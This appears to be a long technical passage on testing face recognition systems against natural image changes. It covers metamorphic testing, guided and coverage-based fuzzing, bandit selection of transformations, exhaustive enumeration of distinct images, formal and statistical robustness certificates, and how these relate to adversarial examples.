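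The tester first lists the conditions in which the system will operate and marks which are normal. At a passport gate, the normal case would be a traveller with a recent passport photograph and no glasses or heavy makeup. The tester collects seed images for the normal conditions and writes a datamorphism, a transformation that imitates the condition, for each abnormal one, such as a dusty lens. If no transformation can imitate a condition, the tester has to collect real photographs of it. Zhu and colleagues give five strategies for running the test: random fuzzing, generating every possible mutant, covering combinations, evolving the test set with a genetic algorithm, and searching for a boundary by taking midpoints.

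The experiment used photographs of 200 people chosen at random from CelebA, a public dataset of celebrities. An editing network called AttGAN made 13 mutants of each photograph: bald, with a fringe, with black, blond or brown hair, with bushy eyebrows, with glasses, changed from female to male, with the mouth slightly open, with a moustache added or removed, with a beard added or removed, with pale skin, and younger. The systems tested were the online services of Tencent, Baidu and Face++, and SeetaFace, an open-source program. The metamorphism required each mutant to score at least 80 against its seed.

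The researchers also ran the four systems on real photographs from PubFig, a dataset with many pictures of each of about 200 public figures. The last column of the table gives the mean similarity between different real photographs of the same person.

| System | Mean for mutants | Lowest mean for one edit | Mutants with no score | Mean for real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 99.70 | 99.07 (glasses) | 85 of 2,600 | 96.38 |
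| Baidu | 94.75 | 91.85 (eyebrows) | 20 of 2,600 | 84.50 |
| Face++ | 93.03 | 89.9 (female to male) | 12 of 2,600 | 86.81 |
| SeetaFace | 80.32 | 67.93 (eyebrows) | 143 of 2,600 | 63.57 |

Zhu and colleagues summarise the results as mean scores, but their rule applies to each mutant, and some mutants can break it even when the mean is high. Tencent's mean for the baldness edit was 99.20, but one photograph scored 74. SeetaFace's mean was below 80 for six of the 13 edits. Its scores for bushy eyebrows had a standard deviation of 12.14, so if they were roughly normally distributed, about 84% of those mutants broke the rule.

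Whether a lower score changes a decision depends on each system's own threshold. SeetaFace's mean score for real photographs of the same person was only 63.57, so a threshold of 80 would reject a large share of genuine pairs. Its low scores here therefore don't establish that it would have mistaken these people for someone else.

Zhu and colleagues left missing scores out of their averages. A score was missing when the system found no face or the connection to the cloud timed out. With SeetaFace, 5.5% of all mutants had no score. Network trouble probably doesn't explain these, because SeetaFace ran on the researchers' own computer.

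The researchers argue that the mutants are valid test cases because the systems gave them high scores. This is circular, because if a high score shows that a mutant is valid, a low score could just as well mean that the mutant is invalid, and the test could never reveal a fault in the system. Having people judge the mutants would have been a better check.

They also argue for validity from the 0.99 correlation between the four systems' mean scores on mutants and on real photographs. With only four systems, one weak system and one strong one can produce a high correlation by themselves. Baidu scored higher than Face++ on the mutants and lower on the real photographs, so the mutant scores did not predict which of those two would do better.

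A tester can learn more by comparing the individual images that fail. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems*, which covers software that marks points on a person's body, compares the number of failures found with and without labels and examines whether different metamorphic rules fail on the same images. Testers of face recognition systems can use the same comparison to save queries, because two transformations that nearly always fail on the same photographs may be exposing the same fault.

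### Guiding the fuzzer by the score

A guided fuzzer keeps promising alterations and builds on them, whereas the basic loop does not use the results of earlier tests. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and a light blur lowers a pair's score from 0.66 to 0.60, while a slight darkening lowers it only to 0.65. The fuzzer keeps the blur and adds mild noise, which lowers the score to 0.49. Darkening this image lowers the score to 0.38, and the match fails. Random draws of single transformations would miss this failure if each of the three changes causes no failure on its own.

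For pairs of different people, the fuzzer keeps the changes that raise the score. Both versions work with black-box access, as long as the service returns a score rather than only a yes or no. The fuzzer should store the settings and apply them to the original photograph each time, because repeatedly altering a saved copy adds rounding and compression errors. It must also check at every step that the whole chain of changes stays within the limit, or it will find failures simply by making the face unrecognisable.

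Guided fuzzing of this kind still relies on random changes, whereas an optimiser selects each change to increase the model's error as much as possible, sometimes using the model's gradients.

### Guiding the fuzzer by neuron coverage

Fuzzers for ordinary programs usually keep an input if it makes the program run lines of code that no earlier input reached. This is no help with a neural network, where nearly every photograph runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead uses neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that at least one test input has activated:

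NC(T, t) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some x in T) / (number of neurons)

Here T is the set of test inputs, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, scaled from 0 to 1 within its layer, and t is a cut-off the tester chooses. If four of a network's six neurons have outputs above 0 but only one is above 0.75, coverage is 67% at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75.

*TensorFuzz* (2018) describes one of the first fuzzers guided by a network's activations. It keeps a collection of inputs, picks one, changes it at random and records the resulting activations. As *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) explains, the fuzzer adds the new input to the collection if its activations are far enough from their nearest neighbour among those already seen. TensorFuzz was better than random search at finding inputs that caused numerical errors and inputs on which the 32-bit and 16-bit versions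 of a network gave different answers. The second use is relevant to face recognition on phones, where developers often shrink the model to fit. A tester can run the full and shrunken models on the same altered photographs and look for different results.

*DeepHunter* (2018) adds changes meant to preserve the image's content, and a choice of six coverage measures. It keeps its inputs in batches. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) notes that DeepHunter's developers ran it on networks and datasets of practical size. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists many successors, including some that choose their changes by tree search or genetic algorithms.

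All of these tools assume that tests with higher coverage are better, but there is a lot of evidence against this. One problem is that high coverage can be too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, after which coverage can no longer guide the search for new tests. In the DeepXplore experiments, however, 10,000 images of digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three small networks. Coverage varies too much with the network and the cut-off to serve as a general standard for when to stop testing.

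Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption directly. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more even activation within each layer, which raises coverage. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites, containing over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that classified digits, classified small photographs of objects or steered a car. They then measured how coverage correlated with three properties of the suites.

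| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more wrong answers | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Contains more natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Spreads the answers more evenly over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The result for natural images is especially bad for anyone testing natural transformations, because a fuzzer that maximises coverage may produce images that no camera would take. But Harel-Canada and colleagues altered pixels by adversarial search, not by blur or rotation, and none of their networks recognised faces. Forcing activations to be more even is also only one way to raise coverage, and it may do harm that other ways would not. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their finding as a lack of correlation and say they don't consider neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test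 generation.

Other work supports this. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, used DeepHunter to generate test cases and retrained models on them. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that coverage rose without a matching rise in model quality, and that DeepHunter was less effective than a gradient search. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier tools found faults because they were searching for wrong answers, and that their high coverage was incidental.

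Ben Braiek and Khomh present their results in favour of coverage, but the results fit this explanation fairly well. They used seven search algorithms to choose chains of transformations that activate new neurons. Starting from 50 images of digits, the algorithm with the highest coverage (94.9%) found 488 misclassified images, while another with almost the same coverage (94.6%) found 1,702. All seven found more disagreements between a full and a shrunken model (24 to 71) than TensorFuzz did (8). So the search helped, but coverage was a poor predictor of which algorithm would find the most failures.

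Researchers still disagree about neuron coverage. In 2022, Ahuja and colleagues wrote that later studies had confirmed its link to wrong classifications. Researchers have also proposed finer measures, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one that works layer by layer. Another alternative, surprise adequacy, favours inputs on which the network behaves differently from how it behaves on its training data. Testers of a cloud service can't measure coverage, but face testers with access to the model can check whether coverage guidance helps on their own system by running a coverage-guided fuzzer and a random one with the same number of queries, and counting the distinct violations each finds on recognisable faces.

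### Learning which transformations to try

A fuzzer can also learn which transformations are most likely to cause failures. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) does this with a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly takes in a situation, picks one of several options and learns from the reward. Here the situation is an image, which a separate network summarises as 512 numbers, and the options are seven transformations. The reward is 1 if the transformed image changes the system's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The bandit picks at random in 10% of tests so that it keeps learning about transformations that seemed unlikely to cause failures.

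Spieker and Gotlieb used a bandit algorithm to choose transformations for testing a classifier of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier's accuracy was 96.6% on the original images, 72.9% when the transformations were random and 54.0% when the bandit chose them. The bandit used 10,000 tests, one per image, while trying all 59 combinations of transformation and parameter on every image would have taken 590,000.

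Each test took about 0.10 seconds with the bandit and 0.06 without it. The bandit lowered accuracy 1.8 times as much but took 1.7 times as long, so it has little benefit for testing a fast model on the tester's own computer but a large one for testing a cloud service that charges for each query or limits the number of queries.

The transformation the bandit chose most often was turning the picture upside down, which changed the answer for 51% of images, compared with 10% for blur. A face recognition tester who allowed this transformation would mainly learn that the system can't recognise upside-down faces. Because the bandit selects whatever earns the most reward, the tester has to restrict it to plausible settings before it starts.

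The same method can search for the point where a system begins to fail. For rotation and shear, a second bandit chooses the angle, and the reward for a failure is larger at smaller angles: 10,000 at 5 degrees, 5,000 at 10 degrees, 2,500 at 15 degrees and so on. Suppose that 3% of images fail at 5 degrees, 10% at 10 degrees and 16% at 15 degrees. The average rewards are then 300, 500 and 400, so the bandit comes to favor 10 degrees. This "robustness boundary" balances how mild the failures are against how often they occur, and it would move if the rewards fell more slowly. It also differs from the boundary the basic loop finds for a single photograph. In the experiment, rotations of 10 degrees or more changed the answer for over 10% of images.

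Because the bandit is designed to find failures, the share of its tests that fail is a poor estimate of how often the system fails in general. A tester who needs that rate should set aside some queries for random sampling.

### Continuous fuzzing

A single round of fuzzing describes one version of a system. Continuous fuzzing has no fixed end, and the tester repeats it on each new version. (Some writers use "continuous" for drawing a parameter from a continuous range, such as any angle between −10 and 10 degrees, instead of from a list of levels. A test can be continuous in that sense and run only once.)

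The process centers on a regression set, a collection of past failures that the tester reruns on every release. For each case, it helps to keep the mildest setting known to fail and the strongest known to pass. A new version has improved on that case if it passes the first, and has got worse if it fails the second. The Morphy tool helps by recording a tester's actions as a script and replaying them later. It also stores where each test case came from and which relations it passed or failed.

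Passing the regression set is weak evidence of general improvement, because the developer may have trained the new version on those failures. For each release, the tester should therefore also run the old and new versions on the same fresh random cases, preferably with people who don't appear in the regression set. If the old version fails on 3% of one random batch and the new version on 2.7% of another, the difference could easily be luck. Using the same batch for both lets the tester list exactly which results changed.

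Spieker and Gotlieb also designed their bandit for repeated use. It keeps what it has learned when testing the next version of a system, and its random choices let it detect when an old weakness has gone or a new one has appeared.

The provider of a cloud service can replace the model without telling its customers. To detect this, a tester can first send the same image files many times in one day to see how much the scores normally vary, then send them every day and compare the exact scores. If the scores from the first day are identical for each image, even a small shift later suggests that the provider has changed something, such as the detector, the network or the scale of the scores. Earlier test results then no longer describe the current service, and the owner may need a new threshold.

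The daily set should include different-person pairs and altered photographs that score close to the threshold, because easy pairs can hide a change. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Tencent's service gave most mutants a score of exactly 100, and such images might score 100 under the new model too. The tester should also record timeouts separately from failures to find a face, and resend the timed-out images, so that a slow network isn't mistaken for a worse detector.

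All of this uses queries, so the tester needs a query budget. Suppose that a service allows 5,000 queries a week. Fifty daily checks use 350. A weekly run of 400 regression cases, each with one failing and one passing setting, uses 800. That leaves 3,850 for new cases. If 2% of these fail and each failure takes six more queries to reduce, a new case takes 1.12 queries on average, so the tester can run about 3,400. Spread over 30 transformations, that is only about 115 tests each per week, so a fault that affects one photograph in a thousand could easily go unnoticed for a month or more.

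## What random testing misses, and when every case can be checked

A fuzzing run that finds no violations puts an upper limit on how common faults are, but it can't rule them out. That requires either checking every distinct image or giving a mathematical proof.

### What a clean random test establishes

Suppose a share p of the settings in the range makes the system fail. One random draw misses these settings with probability 1 − p. If the fuzzer makes N independent draws, the probability that all of them miss is

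(1 − p)^N

| Failing share p | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 3,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

The same formula gives a limit on p after a run with no failures. The tester looks for the failing share at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

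(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. After 3,000 draws without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.1%. If one of the N draws fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/N.

This limit is weaker than it looks when the draws share photographs. A tester might run 100 settings on each of 30 people and count 3,000 draws. If the fault affects every photograph of one person in 50, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 people has it, however many settings the tester tries. For such faults, N is 30 and the limit is about 10%. Spreading the draws over many transformations also weakens the limit for each one. The weekly budget in the fuzzing example allowed about 115 tests per transformation, so a week without failures only shows that each transformation fails less than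 about 2.6% of the time.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that the fuzzer drew from. Suppose the 3,000 draws without a failure were brightness factors spread evenly between 0.25 and 1. The system could still fail throughout a band 0.00075 wide. A fixed camera under constant lighting could keep producing pictures inside that band, and the system would then fail nearly every time.

More random draws narrow the range of possible failure rates but never reduce it to a single value. If exactly one of 100,000 possible images fails and each is equally likely to be drawn, 3,000 draws miss it 97% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 300,000 draws, because random draws often repeat images already tested. Checking every image once takes 100,000 queries and is certain to find it.

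### Counting the distinct images

A parameter such as an angle can take infinitely many values, which seems to make a complete check impossible. But a digital picture has a fixed grid of pixels, and each pixel normally holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Many slightly different angles therefore produce exactly the same file. Pei and colleagues built a tool called VeriVis on this fact. For each photograph and transformation, it works as follows:

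1. For every pixel, list the positions it could move to, or the values it could take, within the chosen range.
2. For each of these, calculate a parameter setting that produces it.
3. Collect the settings from all the pixels, sort them and remove duplicates.
4. Generate one image for each remaining setting and run the system on it.
5. Report every image that breaks the metamorphic relation. If there are none, the system is locally safe for this photograph over this range.

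The settings left after step 3 are the critical parameter values. Any setting between two neighbouring critical values gives the same image as one of the two, so the tester can skip it.

Brightness is the simplest case. If the transformation adds b to every pixel and rounds the result, adding 10.2 or 10.4 has the same effect as adding 10. Only whole-number values of b matter, so the range from −100 to 100 contains 200 altered images plus the original, regardless of the image's size.

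Multiplying the pixels requires checking more settings, because a factor that leaves a dark pixel unchanged after rounding may change a bright one. Pei and colleagues call this transformation contrast, but it is the same operation as the darkening in the worked example at the start. A pixel with value n changes to a new value m at a factor of about m/n, so there are at most 256 × 256 factors to check. They count 32,512 for factors from 0.5 to 2. That is almost exactly the number of pairs (m, n) with a ratio in this range, so it seems to include repeats such as 2/3 and 4/6. Removing them would leave about 20,000. The darkening range from 0.25 to 1 also has at most about 20,000 distinct images. At 50 milliseconds per image, a tester could check them all in 17 minutes and would be certain to find the isolated failure at 0.30.

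Rotation is harder because pixels far from the centre move further than pixels near it. VeriVis rounds each rotated position to the nearest pixel. In a picture of 3 by 3 pixels with its centre at (0, 0), a 30-degree turn moves the pixel at (1, 0) to (0.87, 0.5), which is halfway between two rows and rounds to (1, 1). The corner pixels reach a point halfway between two rows or columns earlier, at about 24 degrees, so any smaller turn leaves the whole picture unchanged.

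The critical angle c at which a pixel from (i, j) reaches a crossing point (i′, j′) is

c = arccos[(ii′ + jj′) / (√(i² + j²) √(i′² + j′²))]

The paper prints ij + i′j′ on the top line, which would give 64 degrees for the 30-degree turn above. A working implementation needs the corrected formula.

The paper's introduction also gives the wrong picture size for its main example. It gives 95,496 as the number of critical angles between −2 and 2 degrees for a picture 299 pixels wide, but the paper's table of critical values lists that number for 224 pixels and 225,552 for 299. The geometry supports the table. Doubling a picture's width gives four times as many pixels, and each travels twice as far on average, so the count should grow with the cube of the width. The cube of 299/224 is 2.38, close to the ratio of the table's two counts, 2.36.

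By the same rule, a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels has only about 12,000 distinct rotations in this range, a benchmark photograph 250 pixels wide has about 133,000, and a 12-megapixel phone picture has hundreds of millions. Only the finished crop has few enough rotations to check them all with little computation, but rotating the crop doesn't test the detection and alignment steps that produce it.

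### What VeriVis found

Pei and colleagues tested 12 transformations on 15 systems. Six were networks that classify photographs into 1,000 classes, four were networks that steer a car, and five were commercial image-labelling services, including Amazon Rekognition. The main counts are averages over 10 images for each transformation. For the classifiers, an altered image counted as a violation if its top label differed from the original's.

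The table covers eight of the transformations. The last column gives the results for VGG-16, a classifier that takes pictures 224 pixels wide.

| Transformation | Range | Images at 224 pixels | Images at 299 pixels | Average that failed on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average blur | kernel of 2 to 10 pixels | 9 | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | 200 | 39 (20%) |
| Shift | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 | 400 | 56 (14%) |
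| Contrast | factor of 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 32,512 | 5,359 (16%) |
| Occlusion | every position of one patch | 33,856 | 67,081 | 4,635 (14%) |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 | 225,552 | 8,783 (9%) |
| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 788,544 | 20,863 (9%) |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 810,000 | 711 (0.3%) |

Most of these failures are common enough for random draws to find quickly. If 9% of the rotations of a photograph fail, about 31 random draws have a 95% chance of hitting one. Shear failures on a smaller network called MobileNet were much rarer. On average, only about 10 of 250,000 sheared images failed, and 3,000 random draws would miss all of them 89% of the time.

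An average over 10 images can hide how the failures are distributed among them. The 8,783 failing rotations for VGG-16 could mean that it fails on every photograph at 9% of angles, or that it fails on one photograph at nearly all angles and never on the other nine. Random draws would find failures quickly in either case.

None of these tests involved matching faces, so the percentages don't apply to face recognition. A classifier with 1,000 labels can easily switch between two similar breeds of dog, but a face recognition system straightens the face first, and a clear pair usually scores well above the threshold. Failures on slightly tilted photographs may therefore be much rarer. Random draws would then be less likely to find them, and a complete check would be more useful.

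According to the paper's summary, VeriVis verified the tested properties for 31.7% of images on average. This figure matches the mean of only four results, all from MobileNet on a set of 100,000 photographs. The four transformations were median blur, erosion (which replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby), dilation (which uses the brightest) and reflection. Each has only three or four settings, and two of the three reflections turn the picture upside down, which few face recognition systems need to handle. The result doesn't show how many photographs would pass under all 95,496 rotations. Pei and colleagues report that the share of verified images fell as the number of settings rose.

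They also compared VeriVis with a gradient search, which uses the model's internal calculations to move towards a failure. On brightness, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations. But this comparison counts every failing setting separately, even when several belong to the same photograph. If a photograph fails at 65 brightness settings and the search stops after finding one, the ratio is 65 to 1, although both methods have shown that the photograph can fail. The comparison is fair for a developer who wants to find all the failures, but it greatly overstates the advantage for a tester who wants to know which photographs are vulnerable.

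That map shows whether failures follow a pattern. On the photograph that Pei and colleagues plotted for average blur, MobileNet nearly always failed once the kernel was wider than 6 pixels. Its failures under brightness changes had no obvious pattern. The halving method used to reduce a fuzzer's findings therefore suits blur better than brightness.

A complete check also covers only the range tested, so a system found safe up to 2 degrees of rotation could still fail when its camera is tilted by 2.5. When Pei and colleagues widened the rotation range for one of the steering networks from 2 degrees either way to 3, the average number of violations more than doubled, from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1.

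### What a complete check costs

Checking all the rotations of one photograph on VGG-19, a slightly larger classifier, took 714.5 seconds (about 12 minutes) on a laptop with a 2016 graphics card. Checking all the shears took 31 minutes. Nearly all of this time was spent running the network, so the total depends mainly on the number of images and the speed of the model.

For an open face recognition model, the tester can save the embedding of each altered image and compare it with any number of reference photographs using almost no extra computation. One run then covers both same-person and different-person pairs, and can also cover several decision thresholds.

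Cloud services cost more. Pei and colleagues paid $0.001 per query, so 95,496 queries would cost about $95 for one photograph. Amazon Rekognition took 0.796 seconds per call in their tests, so sending the images one after another would take 21 hours. They did not run rotation on any of the five services.

The price has not changed for small users. *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists $0.001 per image for the first million images each month, for both face comparison and labelling, with lower rates for larger volumes. If AWS bills each comparison as one image, checking 100 photographs in a month for a single transformation over 4 degrees would take 9.5 million queries and cost about $6,900. Checking 1,000 photographs would cost about $46,000.

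Time is less of an obstacle, because a tester can send many calls at once. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* lists default limits of 5 to 100 calls a second, depending on the region and operation. Testing one photograph takes about 5 hours at 5 calls a second and 16 minutes at 100. A shorter run also lowers the risk that the provider replaces the model partway through.

If a photograph fails at 9% of angles, 31 random queries will probably reveal a failure, for about three cents. It therefore makes sense to test every photograph at random first and save the complete check for the most important ones that pass. The tester should also run the complete check in random order, so that any common failure turns up early and the run can stop. On a paid service, continuing past the first failure is worthwhile only if the owner needs to know where all the failures are.

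### Where enumeration breaks down

A complete check covers one photograph, or one pair of photographs in face verification. Another photograph of the same person has different pixels and needs its own check. To generalize to other people, the tester has to sample photographs, and the 3/N limit applies again. If 300 randomly chosen photographs of different people all pass a complete check, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of photographs from the same source would fail.

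The counts for rotation also depend on rounding each position to the nearest pixel. Most photo software instead takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, so each value passes through many shades as the angle changes, rather than jumping once. This could easily multiply the number of distinct images by ten or more. The critical angles would also depend on the shades in each picture, so the tester could not reuse one list for all photographs of the same size.

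Nearest-pixel rotation leaves small jagged steps along edges. A camera held at an angle doesn't produce these steps, so some failures may come from them and not from the tilt. Handling every nearest-pixel rotation also doesn't prove that a system can handle smoothly blended rotations.

Combining transformations multiplies the number of images to test. Two hundred brightness settings and 95,496 rotations make about 19 million images, which would cost over $12,000 to test for one photograph at AWS's current prices. Testers can't skip combinations just because each transformation is safe alone. Pei and colleagues combined blur, brightness and shifts on MobileNet and found more violations than the product of the numbers for the separate transformations.

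Testers can't check every case of random noise, because it changes each pixel separately. A grey picture of only 28 by 28 pixels has 256^784 possible versions, a number with almost 1,900 digits. This matters because noise was the most damaging type of picture corruption in Kang and colleagues' face benchmark. Testers can fix one noise pattern and check every strength of it, but that leaves all the other patterns untested.

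Some complicated effects have few settings. Pei and colleagues imitated fog by laying a fog-shaped mask, blurred by different amounts, over the picture. Since only the size of the blur varied, VeriVis could check every case, and it found hundreds of violations in MobileNet, a Google service and a steering network. This check covers only that one mask, though, and real fog has many other shapes.

### Proving robustness without running every image

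Formal certification gives a mathematical proof about a whole range instead of checking a list of images. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes such methods by their guarantees. A method with a Boolean guarantee either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, as VeriVis does for one photograph. An approximate guarantee gives provable limits on the network's output. A statistical guarantee allows a stated chance of error.

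One common approach is to track a range of values through the network. Suppose brightening lets a pixel x take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. A neuron that computes 2x − 1 then has an output between −0.2 and 0.2. If the network replaces negative values with zero, as many do, the range becomes 0 to 0.2. Repeating this for every neuron in every layer gives a range for each number in the embedding, and those ranges give a value that the similarity score cannot fall below. If that value is above the decision threshold, no permitted brightening can break the match.

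The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones. If one neuron computes x and another computes 1 − x, their sum is always 1, but if x can vary by 0.2, adding their separate ranges gives anything from 0.8 to 1.2. The excess builds up over many layers. A system whose true lowest score is 0.52 might get a calculated lowest score of 0.36, which is below a threshold of 0.40. That result proves neither that the system is safe nor that it fails. The tester can split the brightness range in half and try each half separately, but this takes more computing time.

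DeepG, a method published in 2019, extends this idea to rotation and other geometric changes. It divides the range of angles into short intervals. Within each interval, it uses two sloping lines to bound each pixel's value as the angle changes. Another program then traces these bounds through the network. Because the bounds all depend on the same angle, they reflect how the pixels turn together, which keeps the ranges narrower. DeepG also handles blended pixels, so it covers smooth rotations that VeriVis leaves out.

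Other methods always reach a definite answer if they have enough time. They consider which neurons are on and which are off, and a network with n such neurons can have up to 2^n combinations. Pei and colleagues noted in 2017 that one of these tools, Reluplex, had handled only networks with five inputs and about 300 neurons. A network that takes a colour face crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking software, describes how tools have since improved by calculating ranges before splitting the problem into cases. Researchers have also extended verification to object detection and to networks that use low-precision numbers.

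### Limits on how fast the score can change

A different kind of certificate uses the Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L × d. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 review, explains that a classifier with a known constant can certify its answer after a single run. This also works for face comparison, because when embeddings have length 1, the similarity score can't change by more than the embedding moves. If a pair scores 0.71 and the threshold is 0.40, changing the photograph by less than 0.31/L can't undo the match.

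Almost every standard network has such a constant, but finding a useful value is difficult. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), multiplying the layers' constants takes little computation but usually gives a value of L that is far too large. Suppose a network has 50 layers with a constant of 1.2 each. The product is about 9,100, so the guaranteed distance is 0.000034. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by one shade moves the image by 0.0039, which is already beyond that distance. Zhang and Sun describe formal analysis of face recognition systems, such as measuring this constant, as extremely time-consuming.

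Developers can instead train the network to keep L small. Paik, Kim and colleagues did this with L equal to 1 in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (2024). Most earlier certificates were for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Paik and colleagues extended the theory to face recognition systems, which have to compare people who were not in their training data. They found that one training method gave typical face recognition systems very small guaranteed distances, and proposed another that gave larger ones.

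These guarantees cover small adversarial changes to pixels, but natural transformations move a picture much further. Even with L equal to 1, the pair above is safe only up to a distance of 0.31. Adding b to every pixel of a grey 112 by 112 crop moves it by 112b, so the guarantee holds only up to b = 0.0028, which is less than one shade and too small for a viewer to see. A certificate of this kind can therefore be valid but useless to an owner for judging how the system handles dim light.

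The software that issues certificates can also be wrong, so it matters how its developers checked it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certifiers could be exploited to certify answers that were not robust. Some relied on power iteration, which estimates how much a layer can stretch its input by applying the layer repeatedly. If power iteration stops early, the estimate can be too low, which makes the guaranteed distance too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that the code meets its specification.

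### Certificates from random sampling

Random sampling can also support a guarantee about every setting in a range, but only if the owner changes the system. In randomized smoothing, the system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves how far the input can move before that answer could change. For a system with two possible answers, the distance is

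R = σ Φ⁻¹(q)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, q is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share q of the curve below it. The method works with any network, however large. Nobody can calculate q exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from a sample and gets a statistical guarantee.

TSS, or transformation-specific smoothing, published in 2021, applies this to natural transformations. For brightness, it adds a random brightness shift to each copy instead of pixel noise. Suppose σ is 0.1 and all 3,000 copies match the reference photograph. By the 3/N rule, q is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09, and multiplying it by σ gives about 0.31, so the majority answer stays the same for any brightness change up to 0.31, ignoring pixels that reach pure black or white.

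Smoothing is a poor choice for brightness alone. A change of 0.31 is about 79 shades in either direction, so VeriVis could check the whole range with fewer than 160 queries. Its result would also apply to the system people already use, whereas the smoothing guarantee applies only if the owner runs the system on thousands of altered copies of the image for every decision. Smoothing is more useful when there are too many possible images to list.

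Rotation needs an extra step because rotations, unlike brightness changes, do not add up exactly. Turning a picture by 3 degrees and then by 4 gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 7, because each turn blends the pixels again. TSS therefore tests closely spaced angles and calculates how much the picture could change between them. It then uses ordinary pixel noise to certify each tested angle against changes of that size.

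Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, combined smoothing with StyleGAN, a network that generates faces from lists of numbers. They used five directions in which changing those numbers alters head pose, age, gender, smile or eyeglasses. With δᵢ for the change in attribute i and εᵢ for the most they allow, they accept any combination for which

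(δ₁/ε₁)² + (δ₂/ε₂)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1

The certificate describes how far the attributes can vary together before the answer might change. If a face's pose changes by half of its allowed amount, its smile can still change by 87% of its own allowed amount, as long as nothing else changes. Such changes are much closer to everyday variation than a small change to each pixel.

The guarantee still depends heavily on the generator. It covers only faces that StyleGAN can produce, and its limits are set in units that don't translate directly into degrees of head turn. Pérez and colleagues assume that changes within these limits preserve identity, which is doubtful for age and gender, as the earlier editing experiments showed. They also treat recognition as a choice among a fixed set of people, whereas a border gate has to process new travellers every day.

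As of October 2026, no published certificate appears to cover rotation or blur of ordinary photographs through a complete face recognition system, including the detector. If the transformation has few enough settings, a system's owner can get such a guarantee for a single photograph by testing every setting. A customer of a cloud service can do the same, since this needs only black-box access, whereas the range and Lipschitz methods require the model itself.

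## Searching for the worst case, and the relation to adversarial examples

A fuzzer and an attacker can both search for a change to a photograph that reverses the system's decision. They differ in which changes they allow and in how they pick the next one to try. An adversarial example is a failure found by deliberate search, so a tilted photograph counts as one if a search picked the angle. Most research on adversarial examples, however, allows any small change to any pixel, including changes that no camera would make.

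### One question, two sets of changes

For two photographs x and r of the same person, a fuzzer looks for a parameter c in the range C at which h(T(x; c), r) = 0. An attacker who can edit pixels looks for an image x′ with

h(x′, r) = 0 and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change allowed. Researchers usually measure the change in one of two ways. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

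*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of attack dodging. The attacker pushes the two embeddings as far apart as the limit allows. In the opposite attack, impersonation, the attacker starts with photographs of two different people and tries to make the system match them by pulling their embeddings together.

The two sets of changes differ enormously in size. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If an attacker can change each value by up to 8 in either direction, there are 17^37,632 images to choose from, a number with about 46,300 digits. Rotating the same crop by up to 2 degrees either way gives only about 12,000 images.

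Changes of up to 8 shades per pixel outnumber natural transformations but don't include all of them. A slight rotation can move a dark eyebrow onto pixels that showed pale skin, which changes their values by far more than 8 shades. A system that withstands every 8-shade change could therefore still fail on a small tilt.

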